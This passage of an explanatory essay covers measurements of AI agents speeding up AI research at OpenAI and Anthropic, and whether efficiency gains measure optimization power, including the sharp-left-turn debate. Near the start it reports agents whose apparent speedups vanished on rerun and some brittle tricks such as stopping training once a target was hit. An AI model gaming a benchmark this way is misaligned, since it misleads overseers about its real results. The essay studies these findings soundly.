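### Giving the same problem to AI agents

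METR then gave the problem to AI agents and compared them with people by what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better choice only when the budget is smaller than that.

Six models each worked for up to five days with a budget of up to $10,000, starting from a record of about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Their expenditure horizons were $3,300 and $2,300. If a 1% improvement costs people $10,000, the horizons rise to $14,400 and $9,400, so the exact figures mean little without a good estimate of human effort.

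The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for only 50–60% of those speedups. Some of the other changes were brittle tricks, such as stopping training as soon as the model reached the target. Most of the acceptable changes were small adjustments to settings, though he was impressed by a new way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying how long each training step took.

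According to Cunningham and colleagues, agents find some improvements cheaply at first, but their returns then diminish much faster than people's. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR gave each agent constant access to 32 chips. Still, some contributors spent only a few thousand dollars on chips over many records, which suggests that good judgment can make many experiments unnecessary, at least on small models.

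These results are for mid-2026 agents working alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have since developed much stronger models, and their researchers mostly work with agents. Together they can achieve more than either would separately.

### How much research agents do at OpenAI

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, puts the median at $2,400. The increase is roughly in line with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The heaviest users use up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

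At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, a researcher costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day, half the list price of the median researcher's agents. On these figures, the spending-share argument implies that extra agents would now add more to research effort than extra people. But OpenAI probably runs its own models for well below list price and probably pays its researchers much more than $150 an hour, so agents may still have the smaller share of spending. The median researcher made only modest use of agents in January, so that share is growing fast.

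In October, AI agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without any help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

People still make most of the important choices. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale a system up. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what AI agents wrote. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

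Recipes may not improve in proportion to research activity. Researchers were running more experiments than ever in August, but they also had much more compute than in 2025. OpenAI expects the tasks that agents can't do to become the bottleneck and says compute may matter more as other limits ease.

### How much faster progress has become at Anthropic

The best evidence on results comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and analyzing internal data. They estimate that the company's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise them.

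That judgment rests partly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

METR guesses AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's staff also say much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

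In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translate METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on training compute, which agents do little to increase.

Suppose better recipes and more training compute each supplied half of the earlier progress. If AI speeds up only the recipe half, recipes have to improve 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast:

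0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7

More than half of the current improvement in Anthropic's recipes would then depend on AI. This assumes an equal split, and METR's range includes much smaller effects. Even so, it would be a mistake to credit a 2026 efficiency gain to people alone.

Anthropic has to make the same kind of attribution under its own safety policy, which sets a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speedup must plausibly come from AI rather than more compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic said it might do so imminently.

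### When better models speed up the next ones

If agents help produce better recipes, and better recipes produce better agents, progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. In September, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong this feedback would have to be for that to happen. On Epoch AI's index, one extra point requires roughly 15% more effective compute. With λ/β at about 1, a lasting 15% increase in research effort eventually produces about 15% more efficiency. So if each new point raises research effort by more than 15%, the resulting efficiency gain is eventually more than enough to reach the next point.

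Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The true figure was probably lower, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, but Cunningham and colleagues expect it to rise as models improve.

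Lifland and colleagues think the speedup from AI has been rising quickly. Before METR's report, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November. All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The METR report was their largest single reason, so much of the report's uncertainty carries over to the forecast. The forecast also depends on whether labor can replace experiments. If the second estimate by Whitfill and Wu is closer to the truth, a shortage of chips for experiments could still limit progress, even with millions of AI researchers.

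Agents also complicate the distinction between the two searches that produce a model. An agent that improves a recipe gets its ability from an earlier training run. Its discoveries count towards the next model's efficiency because they come from the research loop, but part of the credit belongs to the compute and gradient descent that produced the agent.

Companies could do much more to separate the contributions of labor and experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of each, although this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

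## Whether efficiency gains measure optimization power

We can know how large an efficiency gain is, and who or what produced it, without knowing how much searching it took. The best-known measure of that search is optimization power, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in two 2008 blog posts, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. He meant it to describe how strongly a person, a computer program, natural selection or any other process steers towards what it prefers.

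The calculation needs a set of possible outcomes, a ranking from worst to best, and a probability for each outcome if nothing were steering. Then

optimization power = −log₂ P

where P is the probability that a random outcome would be at least as good as the one reached. If there are eight equally likely outcomes, the best is worth 3 bits. The second best is worth 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits.

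An outcome can score very highly without being the best possible. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla. Faster and safer cars are possible, but almost no other arrangement of the same atoms would be a car.

### Recipes in bits

To apply this to AI research, let the outcomes be the recipes a researcher could choose, ranked by how much compute they need to reach a fixed loss. Suppose the researcher finds one that needs half as much as the reference recipe. Its optimization power depends on how many of the available recipes are at least as good:

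| Recipes with a gain of at least 2 | Optimization power | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| One in two | 1 bit | 2 |
| One in 1,000 | 10 bits | 2 |
| One in a million | 20 bits | 2 |

The same amount of optimization power can also produce very different efficiency gains. A researcher who tests 1,000 random recipes and keeps the best will usually end up with one in about the top thousandth, which is worth roughly 10 bits. The gain might be 1.01x if the recipes hardly differ, or 100x if a few are vastly better than the rest. The number of bits depends only on how the recipes rank, so squaring every recipe's gain would not change it.

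Large gains sometimes come from very easy searches. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) looked at a setup based on GPT-3's recipe that many researchers use as a baseline for testing optimizers. For a 100-million-parameter model, changing only the learning rate made training up to twice as fast. If one learning rate in 16 works that well, finding it takes 4 bits.

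The team then compared eleven optimizers, carefully tuning the settings of each. The fastest, including Muon, came from years of research on using matrices to adjust the gradient. They were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Wen and colleagues measured speed by the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss. These optimizers can add up to 10% to the computation in each step, so they may save almost no FLOP at the larger size. A few trial runs to tune the learning rate produced a larger gain than the years of research behind these optimizers.

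The optimizer results also show that an efficiency gain can change with scale while optimization power in bits stays the same. If the eleven optimizers kept the same ranking at every size, picking the best one would always count as log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, even as its advantage over AdamW shrank.

### Counting the good learning algorithms

Researchers rarely know what fraction of the possible recipes would have worked. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) measured it for very simple learning algorithms. The team generated short programs at random from basic mathematical operations and counted how many learned a task better than a human-designed reference algorithm. For linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data, about one program in 10⁷ did, which makes it a 23-bit target. On other tasks that the team still considered trivial, good programs could be as rare as one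 in 10¹², or 40 bits.

The team made the search easier by allowing only operations that a solution needs and fixing each program's length to that of a known solution. Without these restrictions, the numbers would have been higher.

Most automated searches for better neural networks are much easier still, because they combine layers that experts have already designed. Real and colleagues note that good networks are so common among these combinations that random search often does nearly as well as sophisticated methods. Finding one might then take a few bits of optimization, compared with dozens when starting from basic operations, because the people who designed the layers supplied the rest.

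A research team in 2026 is in a similar position. It chooses among variations on the Transformer and never considers the vast number of programs that learn nothing. Its choice may be worth only a few bits, because earlier researchers have already excluded nearly everything else. A commenter once asked Yudkowsky how much credit a car's designer deserves compared with the surrounding society. He replied that this is partly why he speaks of optimization processes. His example was a nuclear power plant, which requires an economy and a history of science as well as the crews that build it.

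### When a twofold gain is worth one bit

Gains and bits do match in one special case. Suppose training were blind sampling, in which a computer draws complete sets of parameters at random, tests each one and keeps the best. The conversion then works as follows:

1. The best of n draws usually falls in about the top 1/n, so it is worth about log₂ n bits.
2. Since log₂ 2n = log₂ n + 1, doubling the number of draws adds one bit.
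3. With blind sampling, a compute-equivalent gain of f means that the reference recipe needs f times as many draws to do as well.
4. Measured against random draws from the reference recipe, the better recipe is therefore worth log₂ f extra bits.

A twofold gain is worth one bit, a threefold gain 1.6 bits, and the extrapolated 22,000-fold gain for 2014 to 2023 only 14.4 bits. Compute growth converts the same way, so if recipes improve threefold in a year while compute grows fivefold, recipes add 1.6 bits and compute adds 2.3. Recipes then account for 41% of the added bits, which is the same as their share of progress on a log scale. It is therefore coherent to say that an efficiency estimate measures a share of optimization, but this depends on training being a lottery.

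Nearly random search can work once a model has been trained. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the parameters of language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They tested many noisy copies on a small set of problems and let the best 50 vote on each answer. With the same training compute, this mostly matched or beat standard methods such as reinforcement learning. If the 50 are the best of 5,000 copies, each is in the top 1%, which takes 6.6 bits of optimization power. Part of the improvement came from better formatting of answers, and voting with 50 copies takes 50 times as much compute per answer.

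The method works because useful changes are common near the parameters of a large trained model. In a follow-up, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), random search improved 12 of 18 models on the GSM8K school mathematics problems. In those models, about a fifth of the random changes helped, so finding one took only 2.3 bits.

### Why gradient descent is not a lottery

Training a model from scratch, by contrast, finds parameters that random guessing would almost never find. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, asked how likely a random draw of parameters would be to behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters. Their estimate is one in 10^360,000,000, or about 1.2 billion bits. If xAI had used all of Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for blind guesses, at one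 operation per guess, the search would have been worth 89 bits.

Gradient descent gets so much further than blind sampling because each step follows the slope of the loss and starts where the last one ended.

A lock with 100 on-off switches illustrates why a twofold efficiency gain has no fixed value in bits. The lock's display shows how many switches, counting from the left, are correct before the first wrong one. Someone guessing blindly would need about 10³⁰ tries, but someone who reads the display can fix the first wrong switch each time and open the lock in at most 100. After 50 tries, at least the first 50 switches are right, which amounts to 50 bits. Doubling the tries to 100 adds another 50 bits, whereas doubling the number of blind guesses would add only one. A method that halved the compute needed for each try would therefore add 50 bits for someone who could previously make 50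 tries, but only 10 for someone who could make 10.

Blind sampling also describes research poorly, since people build on earlier results. In *AutoML-Zero*, an evolutionary search that made random changes to the best programs so far was five times as efficient as random search on linear regression. On a harder task with nonlinear data, random search found nothing, while the evolutionary search rediscovered small neural networks and the gradient descent procedure that trains them.

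The figure of 1.2 billion bits is probably too high as a measure of optimization power as Yudkowsky defines it. Scherlis and Belrose counted only networks that behave like Pythia 31M, whereas his definition includes every network that does at least as well. Their method also tends to underestimate how much of the parameter space such networks occupy, and they say it's unclear how close their estimate is to the true value. The figure also depends on how similar the behavior has to be. By the trend they report, allowing ten times as much difference would cut it by about 50 million bits. But none of this seems likely to bring the figure anywhere near 89 bits.

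The figure measures how specific a network is, so a higher figure doesn't mean a better model, either. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier to do badly on new images, and by their measure it was more improbable than an ordinary classifier.

Their work also suggests that better recipes can reduce the number of bits that gradient descent has to supply. They favor the hypothesis that the architecture makes simple, widely applicable solutions abundant among the possible parameter settings, and the optimizer only has to find one with a low loss. Suppose one setting in 2¹⁰⁰ is good enough under the old recipe and one in 2⁶⁰ under the new one. Gradient descent now needs 60 bits instead of 100 for an equally good model. Whoever found the recipe did not necessarily supply the other 40 bits. If half the candidate recipes would have worked just as well, finding this one took only one bit.

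### What the measure leaves out

Much of the criticism of Yudkowsky's measure concerns which options to count. Picking the best of eight plausible learning rates is worth 3 bits. Adding eight million absurd rates to the list raises that to 23 bits, although the researcher has done nothing more. The result depends as much on the probabilities assigned to the options as on the list. Improving a model's school mathematics can take two bits starting from a large trained model, but would take an astronomical number starting from random parameters.

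A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of proposed measures, thinks that choosing the right baseline is essentially the whole problem. Getting a taco is much easier in Berkeley than in a desert, so a fair baseline has to include facts about the surroundings. Another commenter objected that someone who knew exactly how a process worked would find its results unsurprising, and so would have to conclude that it did no optimizing. The reply was to calculate the surprise as if no optimizer were present. That answers the objection in principle, but applying it here requires deciding what AI development would look like without researchers. The baseline might be random programs, or the 2012 recipe repeated forever.

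Yudkowsky recognized that the answer can depend on the point of view. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue wrote the program once, but the program itself had to search for good moves in every game. Gradient descent raises the same difficulty, because people wrote the procedure once and it now finds billions of parameters in run after run. The definition doesn't settle whether those bits of optimization belong to the procedure or to the people who wrote it.

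The measure also doesn't account for effort. A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that if time, resources and the number of options tested don't count, the best method is usually to try everything. Yudkowsky had already suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used, and he reserves "intelligence" for optimization that is efficient by that standard.

That distinction is important for interpreting efficiency estimates, because they hold the result fixed and compare the resources. Suppose reaching a certain loss takes b bits, measured against one common baseline. The old recipe needs compute C and the new one needs C/f. The ratio of their bits per FLOP is

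(b ÷ C/f) / (b ÷ C) = f

and b has dropped out. A compute-equivalent gain is therefore a ratio of efficiencies in Yudkowsky's sense, and it is the same whether b is 10 or a billion. It also describes the wrong search for measuring researchers' effort. It says how much more efficiently training finds a good model under the new recipe, not how hard it was for people to find that recipe.

### Counting how much better an outcome is

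An obvious way to make bits of optimization power track efficiency gains more closely is to count how much better an outcome is, as well as how it ranks. The second-best of three recipes seems to deserve more credit if it's almost as good as the best than if it barely beats the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for such a measure using utilities, numbers that represent how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another.

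Optimization is hard to measure because utilities have no natural zero or unit. Multiplying them all by ten, or adding five to each, leaves the preferences they describe unchanged, so a good measure of optimization shouldn't change either. An earlier attempt by Alex Altair, based on how quickly utility rises, fails this test.

The post tries measuring every utility relative to the worst possible outcome. The score is then the share of expected utility under the baseline that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. This passes the test but makes the score depend far too much on the worst outcome. Adding an even worse outcome to the list changes the score, even if that outcome has no chance of happening.

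Another approach comes from John Wentworth, who converts utilities u(x) into probabilities:

p(x) = 2^u(x) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives −log₂ p(x) = log₂ Z − u(x), so each extra unit of utility lowers −log₂ p(x) by one bit. The bits only restate utility, and their number depends on the unit chosen for it.

Wentworth's method can produce any exchange rate between efficiency gains and bits when applied to recipes. If utility is log₂ f, where f is the compute-equivalent gain, a twofold gain is worth one bit. If utility is 10 log₂ f, the same gain is worth ten bits, although the preferences are the same. With blind sampling, the rate of one bit follows from how the search works, but with recipes it follows only from the choice of unit. The post ends without a measure its authors are happy with.

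### Pope's comparison with evolution

Much of the interest in measuring the two searches comes from an argument about human evolution. Some AI researchers expect a "sharp left turn", in which AI systems suddenly become much more capable, and they point out that something similar happened to humans. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, from April 2023, Quintin Pope argues that the human jump had a cause that AI development lacks:

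1. Natural selection adjusts a species' genes once per generation, but each brain learns throughout its life. At a conservative two updates per second over 20 years, one brain makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation.
2. In most species, nearly everything an animal has learned disappears when it dies, so only the slow genetic changes accumulate.
3. Human culture allowed some of the learning to survive. Even if only one part in 10,000 did, knowledge would accumulate about 100,000 times as fast as through genes.
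4. AI developers don't throw away learning on this scale. Pope's example is GPT-4, for which he doubts that all the tuning took even as much compute as the final run.
5. AI development therefore has no comparable reserve of wasted learning that could suddenly become useful.

Pope says that evolution gave learning within a lifetime "billions of times more optimization power" than genetic selection. He gets this figure by counting updates, not by measuring Yudkowsky's bits or efficiency gains, while his comparison for GPT-4 is about compute. An update can accomplish a lot or very little, so a billion times as many updates needn't mean a billion times as many bits. Pope thinks each update in a brain probably accomplishes more than a genetic one, which would make the true gap larger than his count.

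The choice between counting updates and counting compute also matters for AI. A typical run by Kaplan and colleagues took 250,000 steps. If researchers revise the recipe once per run, gradient descent makes 250,000 updates for every one of theirs. The difference in compute is much smaller, and for some companies it goes in the other direction, because their experiments and other research use several times as much compute as their final runs. Those figures make Pope's guess about GPT-4 look doubtful for later models. But his argument only requires the discarded compute to be far less than a billion times the final run's, and a factor of ten still meets that condition.

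### Replies from Byrnes and Mowshowitz

Steven Byrnes replied that Pope's analogy does hold for the world as a whole, rather than for a single developer. Companies and research groups start new training runs, which correspond to brains learning within a lifetime. The methods that do best on benchmarks attract funding and imitators, which corresponds to natural selection. Byrnes says this outer process has billions of times less optimization power than the training runs.

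Pope answered that he didn't expect any developer to suddenly get five to nine orders of magnitude more compute than all earlier ones. Byrnes thought this missed the point, because a better algorithm could make one run much more capable than any before it without such a jump in compute. Pope agreed that this was more likely, but said the mechanism would differ from the one in human evolution.

Neither calculated the ratio. In bits, Byrnes's figure isn't absurd. If the field picked the best of 1,000 published methods each year, that selection would amount to about 10 bits. The estimate for training one tiny language model is 1.2 billion bits, about a hundred million times as much. But the 10 bits cover only the choice among finished methods, not the thought that went into inventing them, which may be most of the search.

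In *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz questions why the gap has to be in the billions, when it might be enough for the inner process to be better at the optimization that matters. He also objects that Pope seems to count only deliberate pressure on the inner process, instead of the effect of everything developers do.

Pope replied that he had listed the conditions for repeating evolution's particular mechanism, not for every possible jump. He now said culture had released about nine orders of magnitude more "effectively leveraged" optimization power. But his original post had accounted for most learning being lost and estimated a 100,000-fold advantage, or five orders of magnitude. The figures differ by a factor of 10,000 because the first counts all learning and the second counts only the learning that survives.

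Mowshowitz's second complaint is the best reason to use efficiency estimates in this dispute. If a search's effect matters rather than its number of steps, a compute-equivalent gain at least measures an effect.

### What an efficiency estimate could add

Most of Pope's premises need other kinds of evidence:

| Premise | Evidence it needs | What an efficiency estimate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Brains make about a billion updates for every genetic one | Biology | Nothing |
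| Most animals' learning disappears when they die | Biology | Nothing |
| AI developers discard little compute compared with a final run | Records of experiment compute | Nothing, since a threefold gain could come from ten experiments or ten thousand |
| Improvements carry over from one AI model to the next | Comparisons of recipes over time | A rate, perhaps 3× a year, though part of it may come from scale |
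| There is no large reserve of unused improvement | Tests of recipes that nobody has tried yet | The pace so far, but not how much is left |

Efficiency estimates are most useful as support for the fourth premise. If an old result takes less and less compute to reproduce, something must be accumulating between training runs, even though each run starts from new random parameters. Recipes and data carry the improvement forward, much as culture does for people. The estimates measure how fast this happens, which can't be measured from the number of updates or the amount of experiment compute.

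It is tempting to go further and use efficiency estimates to compare the two searches directly. If recipes improve threefold in a year and compute grows fourfold, the argument would be:

1. Better recipes account for 44% of the year's progress on a log scale.
2. Researchers found the better recipes, and gradient descent did the rest.
3. Each search's share of the progress equals its share of the optimization.
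4. Researchers therefore did 44% of the optimization, so the two searches are fairly evenly matched.

The first step is an ordinary estimate, with the usual uncertainty. The second is already doubtful, because researchers aren't the only source of better recipes, and the fourfold growth in compute came from people buying chips, not from gradient descent.

The third step holds only if training is a lottery. Suppose a developer doubles its compute and also finds a recipe with a twofold gain, so that each accounts for half the progress. If half of all candidate recipes would have done as well, choosing the recipe took one bit of optimization. If only one in a million would have, it took about 20 bits. Even for a model as small as Pythia 31M, gradient descent supplies something like a billion bits. The researchers therefore supplied about one billionth of the total bits in the first case and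 20 billionths in the second, although they account for half the progress in both.

The two kinds of share differ so much partly because a share of progress covers only what changed between two models, while a share of optimization power covers everything needed to produce the finished one. Most of gradient descent's work is common to both models, so a comparison between them leaves it out.

A 44% share of progress is therefore no evidence against a billion-to-one ratio in bits. But such a ratio wouldn't make researchers unimportant. Without the one bit used to choose the better recipe, the developer in the example would have needed twice as many chips.

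A direct measurement of researchers' optimization power would look more like *AutoML-Zero*. It would involve defining a range of possible recipes, sampling some at random, training a small model with each, and counting how many perform as well as the recipe researchers chose. This is feasible for a single setting, such as the learning rate or the ratio of data to parameters. It quickly becomes impractical for a whole recipe, because 1,000 training runs can only detect a success rate down to about one in 1,000, or 10 bits, and each further bit doubles the number of runs needed. The result would also apply only to the chosen range, and choosing a sensible range is a large part of what researchers do.
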